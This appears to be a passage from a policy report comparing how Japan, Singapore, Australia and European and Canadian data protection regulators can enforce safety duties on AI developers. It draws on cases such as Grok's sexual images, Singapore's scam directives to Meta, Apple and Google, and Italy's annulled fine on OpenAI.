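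Ofcom has complained that its tools are weak even against companies it does cover. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, wrote that the regulator can seek a blocking order only while a breach is continuing, that the court process is not especially quick, and that collecting fines from overseas sites with no British assets is "particularly challenging". Griffiths suggested a new power to order urgent interim action.

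The European Commission moved at a similar pace. It ordered X to keep its Grok documents (Jochecová, 2026, *Unthinkable behavior*) and then opened an inquiry under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Rankin, 2026, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*). In early December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was still asking whether the Commission could enforce that law in a case about child abuse images, a kind of case that ought to be among the least contested. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of the old ones.

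Australia's Online Safety Act lets the country's eSafety Commissioner order a service to remove an intimate image, including a faked one, and seek penalties if the service refuses. A removal order helps the person in the picture but doesn't stop Grok from making another image.

Canada reached a conclusion sooner, using an ordinary privacy law. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) records that the commissioner started complaints against X and xAI on January 15. On June 11, the commissioner published findings that Grok's image generation had broken the law, but the commissioner can't impose fines.

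The quickest results came in Southeast Asia, where governments blocked access to Grok. The Philippines blocked it on January 16 and lifted the ban five days later, after xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access after twelve days, once X added safeguards, and Indonesia after about three weeks. These governments got commitments before Ofcom had finished gathering evidence, though the worldwide outcry makes it hard to say which country's pressure moved the company. This does not prove that the fixes lasted. Blocking works best when officials can see the harm and the company wants to return to the market.

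### Can guidance work as an order?

Defenders of Japan's approach would say that companies have reasons to follow guidance even without the threat of fines. A Japanese company deals with the same ministries for decades and needs their permits, help and good opinion, so it may treat their advice as an order. A company that wants public contracts also has to satisfy the officials who award them. On this view, guidance, unlike older laws, can cover any developer and any of the nine safety duties, and officials can give it before anybody gets hurt.

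Guidance does better than most older laws on the coverage and trigger parts of the five-part test. If the Japanese government advised developers to test for dangerous capabilities, a company with strong ties to the government might well comply, even though prosecutors could not charge it for refusing.

Japan's guidance has limited reach because the leading developers are foreign. X's response suggests that even a company with much to lose in Japan may ignore it. X has a Japanese subsidiary and reportedly tens of millions of users in the country, but it let a week pass without replying to the government's letter. X is only one company, though, and its owner has fought regulators all over the world. A developer that seeks corporate and government customers would probably have replied. The government had also asked OpenAI for improvements in 2025, after its Sora video generator produced clips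 that closely resembled Japanese anime. But if guidance works only on companies that care about their standing in Japan, it will fail with those most likely to cause trouble.

Public contracts are unlikely to give Japan the leverage it otherwise lacks. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) describes GENAI, a government platform that gives 180,000 public employees access to generative AI. At an assumed price of $30 per employee per month, the whole platform would be worth about $65 million a year, a small sum for a large frontier developer. Officials also want GENAI to avoid depending too heavily on any one supplier or model, so each supplier would lose less if its contract ended.

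The government intends to use its purchasing to make AI more trustworthy and transparent, and it plans rules for public bodies that adopt AI agents. Such rules could require suppliers to show their test results, but they would bind only companies that want public contracts. The same plan also has the government using the most capable models to look for weaknesses in its critical systems, so it would be reluctant to exclude a company whose model it needed for that work.

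Hidden conduct is even harder to influence. Japanese officials knew about Grok's pictures because the chatbot posted them in public, where a nonprofit could collect thousands of them. A skipped test for biological weapons risk would leave no such public evidence, and neither would a dangerous model running on a developer's own servers. The government could ask about either under Article 25, but a company could decline to answer or give a reassuring answer that officials couldn't check. Officials can't issue guidance about a failure they haven't heard of, even to a company that would treat it as an order.

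Better testing by the state would help with part of this. The government plans to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute, its technical body for evaluating AI, and have it assess frontier models for threats to national security. The institute can examine models already on sale without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's consent to examine unreleased ones. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

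Japan could still legislate. The Act has a review clause with no deadline, and Article 10 requires the government to take whatever legislative measures its AI policy needs. In the July 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office promises to use Article 16 studies more quickly and to review its rules continuously, "including the AI Act", because frontier models have made the risks more serious. The plan's list of governance measures includes no fines and no binding safety duties for developers. It does include a mechanism for sending ministries information about AI risks and incidents, to encourage them to review their own rules voluntarily.

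## How do Singapore and Australia manage without an AI statute?

Singapore and Australia have no general AI law, not even one like Japan's, which carries no penalties. Both publish advice for companies, leave enforcement to existing regulators, and pass narrow laws when a particular harm becomes urgent. This has given them considerable power over social networks, app stores and public chatbots, but much less over how a developer trains, tests and guards a frontier model.

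### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, has written much of Singapore's AI guidance. Its framework for generative AI, finished in May 2024, has nine parts, according to *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by the Singapore law firm Drew & Napier. Some of these parts resemble the safety duties of frontier developers. IMDA encourages developers to disclose test results and known risks in a standard format, let third parties test their models, and set up ways of reporting incidents, but the law does not require them to do any of this.

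IMDA's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is more practical. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), it recommends giving an agent only the access it needs, logging its actions and being able to undo them. It also advises companies to decide in advance who is accountable and whom staff should alert when something goes wrong. In May, IMDA added case studies drawing on more than 50 organisations. This is sensible advice for keeping AI systems stoppable and correctable, but it is most useful to businesses that use agents, and they may know little about how the developer trained the underlying model.

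Singapore has also invested heavily in testing. AI Verify, a government toolkit launched in 2022, helps companies check their systems against 11 principles. A starter kit from January 2026 covers tests of applications built on language models. Drew & Napier list the five risks in the kit: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. These risks matter to a bank or a hospital, but the list does not include a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

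The government also planned to start accrediting outside AI testers by the third quarter of 2026. That could ease the shortage of standardised external audits, but it would not oblige a frontier developer to hire an accredited tester or give one access to an unreleased model.

Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, makes the best case for this approach in *Assurance as Infrastructure*. Lim argues that a small, open economy can't use its own statutes to change how companies build frontier models, but it can make safety measurable and let buyers and insurers turn voluntary tests into conditions of doing business. Regulators also learn what works before they make anything compulsory.

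Buyers will mostly ask for safeguards that protect themselves, though. A hospital has much more reason to demand evidence that a chatbot won't invent drug doses than to ask how the developer guards its model weights.

### Narrow laws, passed quickly

When guidance and existing law fall short, Singapore's parliament tends to legislate against one harm at a time. In late 2024 it banned realistic fake videos and images of candidates in online election advertising. According to Lim, the bill passed about five weeks after it was introduced. Drew & Napier note that the law was the first in Singapore to contain the words "artificial intelligence".

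In 2025, Singapore's Parliament also updated the Penal Code to make it easier to prosecute people who use AI to create intimate images or child abuse material, even if the images are entirely synthetic. Another law passed that year lets police restrict someone's bank account when they have reason to believe the person is about to send money to a scammer.

This speed weakens the common argument that a broad AI act is needed because parliaments are too slow to deal with each harm as it appears. Responding to each harm with a new law works best when the harm is visible and a second occurrence would be tolerable. Election deepfakes and scams meet both conditions. A law passed five weeks after a biological attack would do little for the people already harmed.

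### Orders to Meta, Apple and Google

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in July 2023 and in force since February 2024, lets police order online services to take down criminal content. Police can also issue an "implementation directive", which requires a designated service to adopt a system, process or measure. To issue one, they need only consider it "necessary or expedient" to address an offence on the act's list of scams and malicious cyber activities. They don't need to prove that the company did anything wrong.

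Police sent the first directive to Meta on September 24, 2025. Over roughly a year, they had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that scammers used to impersonate senior government figures. The Ministry of Home Affairs set out the terms in *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). Meta had six days to strengthen its facial recognition measures in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there. If it failed without a reasonable excuse, a court could fine it up to S$1 million (a little under US$800,000), plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction.

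Singapore's government agencies send text messages under the name "gov.sg", and police worried that scammers would copy it on iMessage and Google Messages. Police had already seen more than 120 cases of scammers posing as SingPost, the postal service, on those apps. On November 24, Apple and Google received directives to block or filter the fake names and to make the profile names of unknown senders less prominent. The companies had until November 30 to do this, and both said they would, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

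The first directive to Meta reduced scams that impersonated the listed officials, but scammers switched to impersonating people who were not on the list. Police therefore issued a second directive on January 27, 2026, described in the ministry's *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). It extended the protection to other officials and people at high risk of impersonation, and then to notable Facebook users, with a final deadline of June 30. The police could revise their demands after four months without waiting for a new statute, which is a great advantage for a regulator.

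The overall figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much the directives contributed. Chua (2026), in *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*, reports that scam cases on the services designated under the act fell by 36.5%, from 31,184 in 2024 to 19,787 in 2025. Cases everywhere else fell by about 14%, calculated by subtracting these figures from the national totals. Police issued the first directive with only three months of 2025 left, so it can explain little of the year's decline. Takedown orders may explain more, since police say services obeyed all of them, generally within 24 hours. Even so, scams on TikTok, another designated service, rose by 37.8%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

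Checking compliance took longer than issuing orders. In October 2025 the home affairs minister told parliament that officials would assess Meta's compliance after it submitted its documents, which were due at the end of that month (*Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*, 2025). In February 2026 police were still assessing it. The police have still kept adding requirements, and issued new codes of practice for designated services on August 17, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Issuance Of Codes Of Practice Under The Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026).

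A directive of this kind is close to what a safety regulator would want for frontier AI, because it orders a specific safeguard, sets a deadline and doesn't require proof of a past injury. Singapore might be able to use one against an AI company if it designated the company's chatbot as an online service and criminals were using the chatbot for scams or hacking. The listed offences would still limit what police could demand. Police could perhaps require better safeguards against writing malicious code, but they would struggle to justify an order to test for biological weapons risk or to supervise a model that the public can't use.

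### The Online Safety Commission

Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 created an agency for victims of online abuse, the Online Safety Commission. It opened on June 29, 2026, initially covering five harms: sexual harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), cyberstalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The commission can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of a group or page, or the platform to act, and disobeying an order is a crime. If a platform or administrator refuses, the commission can have internet providers block the site or page, or tell app stores to stop distributing a platform's app in Singapore, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026).

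The commission handled more than 500 reports in its first two months (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*). This shows demand for the service but gives little indication of how often the commission used its stronger powers.

The act also lets people sue over "inauthentic material abuse", which includes harmful fakes made with generative AI. This abuse wasn't among the first five harms the commission took on. The commission's orders, like those of Britain's Ofcom in the Grok case, target the places where abuse appears. It cannot order a developer to act if the developer only supplies the model behind a fake image.

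### Why banks follow guidance

On October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Institutions should make clear who is accountable, assess AI risks throughout a system's life and manage the risks of AI they buy from others, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will also consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents.

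These are guidelines, like IMDA's, but a bank that ignored them would take a much bigger risk, because MAS licenses the bank, inspects it, and can change the conditions under which it does business. After repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred it in November 2023 from making non-essential IT changes for six months and kept requiring it to hold extra capital. A weak approach to AI could count against a bank in the same way, because supervisors judge how well it manages risk overall. MAS also fines firms, including nine financial institutions that it penalised a total of S$27.45 million in July 2025 for failures in their controls against money laundering.

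MAS has no such relationship with a company that trains models. The company has no MAS licence to lose, so MAS can't inspect its laboratory or raise its capital requirement. The guidelines instead make the bank answerable for any AI in its services, including AI that a third party developed or runs, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

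Some of the pressure will reach developers through contracts. Mayer Brown advises companies to negotiate audit rights and incident notification with their AI suppliers, which would be contractual versions of two of the nine safety duties. If every bank in Singapore asked for the same terms, a developer might well agree to them. But a bank can bargain only over the product it buys. It has no standing to ask about a more capable model the developer uses internally, and if a supplier refuses, the bank's main remedy is to buy from someone else.

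Lim accepts that Singapore's model is weakest where no regulator is clearly responsible. Most AI harms arise when a bank, clinic or employer uses a system, and a regulator already oversees that organisation. But a basic failure in the model itself, or a cyberattack launched from abroad with a model's help, may involve no Singapore-based business and no obvious regulator. Lim would leave such risks to the security agencies or to future legislation. The Cyber Security Agency has begun by advising potential victims. In April 2026 it warned that frontier models can reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit software flaws from months to hours, and it urged organisations to patch their systems.

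### Australia's dropped guardrails

Australia came much closer to regulating developers. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. They included managing risks, testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, ensuring that humans could intervene, and keeping records that outsiders could check. The department offered three ways to impose them: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would change those laws, or pass a single AI act.

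The definition of high risk mattered most for frontier developers. The proposal covered risky uses, such as hiring or medical decisions, but also the most capable general-purpose models whatever their use, on the grounds that nobody could foresee every risk they posed. Developers would therefore have had a direct duty to test their models before anyone was hurt, which older laws usually do not impose.

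The proposal lost support as the government turned its attention to productivity. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until regulators had finished looking for gaps in existing law. On December 2, 2025, the government published its National AI Plan, which left out the guardrails. *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) calls this "a major reversal" and connects it to the plan's main economic goal of attracting international investment in data centres.

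The plan makes established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator remains responsible for harms in its own area, and the government promises to fix particular problems as they arise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists work under way on privacy, health care, medical software, copyright and apps that make fake nude images. It also says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needs more regulation, but the plan does not specify what evidence would show this.

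### What the AI Safety Institute can do

The plan's main new body is the AI Safety Institute, which has A$30 million in funding (about US$20 million). It can test models, study their capabilities, publish research, exchange findings with similar institutes abroad and advise ministers. Regulators are supposed to tell it about gaps in the law, and it is supposed to help them make AI companies comply.

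IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the institute is advisory and has no statutory powers. So it can't fine anyone or make a developer hand over an unreleased model, answer questions or delay a launch. If it found in testing that a model already on sale gave real help with a pathogen, it could warn the government and the developer, but would then have to find a regulator whose law covered the problem.

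The plan distinguishes "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, from "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system. It describes the institute as supporting existing regulators on downstream harms. For upstream risks, it offers research, advice and international cooperation, but names no regulator with the power to act. Most of the nine safety duties concern upstream risks.

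### What eSafety has enforced

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has gone further against AI products than most agencies with older powers. Ordering the removal of faked intimate images is only one of its powers. The Online Safety Act 2021 covers individuals, websites and apps, including foreign ones with Australian users.

In Australia's best-known deepfake case, the Federal Court ordered a man in September 2025 to pay A$343,500 (about US$227,000) for posting fake pornographic images of prominent Australian women online. The penalty is large enough to frighten most people who might do the same, but the order put no obligation on the makers of the software.

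eSafety has also acted against "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose services had about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and which featured in cases involving schoolchildren. The company faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million (about US$33 million). By late November it had withdrawn its services from Australia, without a trial or a fine. Here the threat was effective against a foreign company, though the company could keep selling the same product elsewhere.

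The regulator, eSafety, also had some success with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns that Australians were using some of the models to make child abuse material, and people who upload models must now take steps against that kind of misuse. A binding industry standard, in force since December 2024, backed the request. It covers sites that distribute AI models as well as services that generate illegal material. The standard is unusual among older laws because it lets a regulator demand precautions from companies that supply models, although only against particular kinds of content.

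In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four AI companion providers, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. A company that doesn't answer can face court action and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Japan had no comparable power when X ignored its questions about Grok. eSafety had earlier issued X with a A$610,500 penalty for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material, and X was still fighting it in court almost two years later.

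Industry codes add continuing duties. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* lists nine parts of the online industry, each with its own code, and includes AI companion features under social media services. These codes let eSafety act on a missing safeguard before a particular child is harmed, so the older law passes the trigger part of the test. But the safeguard has to concern harmful content, so eSafety would need a different law to penalise a company for leaving its model weights unprotected.

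### The Digital Duty of Care Act

On November 25, 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, its biggest online safety reform since 2021. The Act requires services to reduce foreseeable harms before they happen, and it covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of about A$109 million (US$72 million). To get the bill through the Senate, it accepted a Greens amendment that raised the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The amended maximum is higher than the proposed one for any company with global revenue above roughly US$1.4 billion.

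Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that companies will have to assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists provisions on investigative powers, researchers' access to data and removal notices for fake nudes. The act addresses several weaknesses of older law: it applies to a frontier developer's public chatbot, does not require an injury, produces documents that a regulator can examine, and threatens a fine large enough to matter even to a very large company.

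The act's effect on frontier safety will depend on what counts as harm. The government says the act protects Australians from "seriously harmful material and conduct", and the examples in public debate were threats of violence, pornography, suicide and eating disorders. A chatbot that gave a user instructions for a weapon might also fit that description. If so, eSafety could ask whether the developer had assessed that risk, which would come close to enforcing a duty to test. The Senate committee spent about fourteen pages of its report on the definitions of harm, so companies are likely to contest them. Even a broad reading would exclude a model that the developer used only internally, because the duty applies to services that people in Australia can use.

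Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the act "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that it would burden American companies disproportionately and push platforms to censor lawful speech. Most frontier developers are American, so using the act against one of them could cause a trade dispute.

### Is fixing one gap at a time enough?

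The government makes the usual argument for older laws, which is that they already cover AI and that existing regulators know their fields. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, supports the approach for another reason. In comments published by IDM, Selvadurai argues that AI's uses are so varied that the government does better to look for specific gaps in the law than to write new rules for a technology that keeps changing.

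Later events have partly supported this. When the plan appeared, Goldenfein and colleagues complained that it gave no timetable for a backlog of unfinished reforms, including the digital duty of care. Parliament passed that duty within a year. eSafety was using its existing powers on nudify services and AI companions before the government published the plan.

Critics answer that this works only for problems that some regulator is already responsible for. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, told IDM that applying general laws to AI agents is "like trying to regulate drones with road rules". The Lowy Institute worries about fragmented oversight, and about leaving Australia to adopt rules that other countries have written. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI policy, ran a "stress test" of Australian law, asking a panel of experts whether existing measures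 could manage a set of threats from general-purpose AI. The experts mostly thought they could not. This was a survey of opinion, and a court might read existing law more broadly than the experts did, but the test started from the threats rather than from the existing regulators.

The critics' case is strongest for the most dangerous capabilities. The earlier example of a developer that releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon shows why. Australia's gene technology regulator oversees work with modified organisms, not software, and the consumer regulator deals with unsafe goods and misleading claims. eSafety might have a case under the new act if instructions for a weapon count as harmful material. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, but the plan gives that group no power over developers. Each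 body could deal with some of the consequences, but none has a clear mandate to ask the developer for its test results before release. The 2024 guardrails would have created that duty, although the government would still have had to assign a regulator to enforce it.

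## Which failures by AI developers can data protection law punish?

Data protection law can punish an AI developer for mishandling personal data, such as by training a model on it without a legal ground, hiding this from the people concerned, or leaking users' chats. A developer doesn't break this law merely because its model can help build a weapon, break into computers or resist being switched off.

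Data protection law is better suited than most older laws to enforcing safety duties, because it can require a written risk assessment before a product launches and regulators can order a company to stop what it is doing. Regulators have already used these powers against AI developers, though always over privacy, and their orders have changed developers' behaviour more than their fines have.

### What a regulator has to prove

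The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has influenced privacy laws around the world. To punish a developer under it, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. Personal data: the case concerns information about an identifiable living person. A chat log usually qualifies, as does a web page that names someone. A list of chemical reactions does not.
2. Processing: the developer did something with the data. Collecting, storing, using and sharing all count, so scraping the web for training text does too.
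3. A breached duty: for example, the developer had no lawful basis (such as consent) for using the data, didn't tell people about it, secured it poorly, or failed to report a leak within 72 hours.
4. A remedy that fits: the regulator can order changes, ban the processing or impose a fine. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For some duties, including security and impact assessments, the limits are half that.

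The regulator doesn't have to prove harm and can pursue foreign companies that serve people in the EU, as in the earlier example of chats left in an open database.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with a new privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

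The fine took much longer. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that the regulator announced that December, ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante alleged that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the March leak to it;
- trained its models without first identifying a lawful basis;
- given people inadequate privacy information;
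- launched without age checks;
- not carried out an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

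The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects the Irish regulator to take over the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around product launches. A company could launch a product across Europe without an office there, then open one before any regulator finished its case.

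Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action over the period when generative AI first reached the public. It also argues that the 2023 ban worked, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks. The fine took twenty months, and the first court to review it annulled it.

### Fines on companion chatbots

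The Garante has also fined two makers of AI companions. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together national regulators, lists breaches of the rules on lawful basis, privacy information, excessive data collection and built-in safeguards. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model. Luka challenged the fine in court, and the case was pending when the Garante published its press release, Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025).

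The second fine, on Character Technologies in July 2026, was €158,000, about 1% of the sum the regulator had demanded from OpenAI. The company's faults included poor privacy information and weak protection for children. It also prepared its data protection impact assessment late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. This fine is more relevant to safety than the larger ones because the regulator punished an AI company for not assessing risks on time.

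### Orders and negotiated promises

Italy and South Korea have both issued orders against DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, but neither has fined it. In early 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot had gained millions of downloads, the Italian regulator restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two companies behind it (Garante Privacy, 2026). DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum said the ban was still in place and DeepSeek was effectively shut out of the Italian market.

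South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission was easier to satisfy. DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the commission's request in February 2025, though existing users could keep using the app. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, abroad without proper consent. It recommended that the company delete the transferred prompts and explain its practices in Korean. New downloads resumed in April. Neither regulator asked whether DeepSeek had tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

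Ireland's Data Protection Commission has worked mainly through negotiation, going to court when that failed. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Several technology companies have since planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. According to the Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on December 4, those companies have now promised not to.

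Canadian regulators looked more closely at how a developer had built its models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* summarises a joint investigation by four privacy authorities. They concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had trained its early ChatGPT models unlawfully, because it had collected too much personal information and had not obtained valid consent. By then OpenAI had retired those models and built a tool that masks names and phone numbers in training data. It also promised further changes, with quarterly progress reports until they are all made. The federal office treated the complaint as conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta did not, because they found that models based on scraped data still broke the provinces' consent rules.

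One of the Canadian findings comes close to enforcing a safety duty, because the regulators faulted OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT before fully addressing known privacy risks. If they could make the same finding about biological risks, data protection law would already contain much of what frontier safety advocates want.

### Penalties in the Asia-Pacific

Many of the region's regulators can impose large penalties, or soon will be able to, but the best-known cases in Singapore and Australia concerned health records and did not involve AI.

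| Country | Maximum penalty for a company | Notable case | About AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | S$1 million, or 10% of turnover in Singapore if that is higher | SingHealth and its IT supplier, 2019: S$1 million in total | No |
| Australia | A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or 30% of adjusted turnover, whichever is highest | Australian Clinical Labs, 2025: A$5.8 million (about US$3.8 million) | No |
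| South Korea | 10% of revenue for repeated or serious breaches, under a 2026 amendment | DeepSeek, 2025: recommendations and no fine | Yes |
| Japan | The profit made from the breach, under a 2026 amendment | None yet | n/a |

In the SingHealth case, attackers stole the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from a group of public hospitals in 2018. The Personal Data Protection Commission fined the hospital group S$250,000 and its IT supplier S$750,000 for poor security. The maximum fine has since risen, but the part set as a percentage of turnover counts only turnover in Singapore, so even a very large foreign developer could face a modest maximum. The commission is clear, however, that the law covers AI, and in July 2026 it published guidance on how existing privacy duties apply to generative AI, as *Singapore positions data governance as AI enabler with new guidance* reports (Galvez,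 2026).

Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, received the first civil penalty imposed under Australia's Privacy Act. Attackers had taken data on more than 223,000 people from a business it had recently bought. The Federal Court imposed A$4.2 million of the penalty for poor security and the rest for the company's slowness in assessing and reporting the breach. Frontier developers have similar safety duties to secure model weights and report incidents, so the case shows that courts can punish this kind of failure, although the Privacy Act applied here because the stolen files were about patients.

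Japan's regulator could not previously impose monetary sanctions itself (A&O Shearman, *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*, 2026). Parliament changed this on July 10, 2026, but most of the changes have yet to start. The government must bring them into force within two years of the amendment's official publication on July 17, according to the lawyer 渡邉 (*令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, 2026). Some penalty provisions start earlier, on January 17, 2027 (渡邉, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*, 2026). The law also applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in order to serve customers there (PwC, *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information*, 2026).

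Japan's new penalty will be mild. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that it equals the profit from illegally obtaining or using personal data, and applies only in serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people. A developer that carelessly leaked its users' chats may have made no profit from the leak, and so owe nothing. The same amendment relaxes consent rules for AI development, even for medical histories and criminal records, which makes one of the most likely breaches by an AI developer legal.

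A less noticed change may matter more. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) says the regulator will be able to issue emergency orders when harm is imminent, without first making a recommendation, but only for breaches of the personal information law.

South Korea has moved towards much heavier penalties. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026) links the new 10% maximum to a series of large data breaches at telecoms companies, financial institutions and online platforms. A penalty that size would worry a frontier developer, but it would again apply only to failures involving personal information.

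### Are model weights personal data?

Data protection law might apply if someone steals a developer's model weights, because language models can memorise parts of their training text. Users have sometimes got them to repeat real people's contact details. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should assess case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

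On this view, the theft of model weights that contain recoverable personal data could count as a leak of that data. The developer would have had a duty to secure the weights, and might have to report the theft within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than the five days in the EU's AI code. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view earlier that year, arguing that a language model does not store personal data in the legal sense.

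Even if the Board's approach prevails, its protection of model weights is arbitrary because it depends on how much personal information someone can extract from them. A regulator would set the fine by the harm to the privacy of the people whose information was exposed. A developer that carefully removed personal data before training, as OpenAI now tries to do, would have weaker legal duties to protect the resulting weights, even though they could be just as dangerous if stolen.

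### Is an impact assessment a safety test?

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks to people and how the company will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead, and the regulator can forbid the processing.

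This duty applies before release and carries a penalty, a combination that has been hard to secure in the frontier safety debate. It also produces a document that regulators can demand, so they don't have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. The Garante has already enforced it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026) lists Article 35 among the provisions that Character Technologies broke.

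An ambitious regulator might try to stretch the duty to cover dangerous capabilities. People's "rights and freedoms" include the right to life, and nearly every frontier developer has trained its models on large amounts of personal data. The regulator could therefore argue that if a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer should have included that risk in its assessment.

The weakness of this argument is that Article 35 requires an assessment of "the impact of the envisaged processing operations on the protection of personal data". A model learns how to make pathogens from the biology in its training text, so deleting every name and private detail from that text would remove the privacy risk without reducing the biological one.

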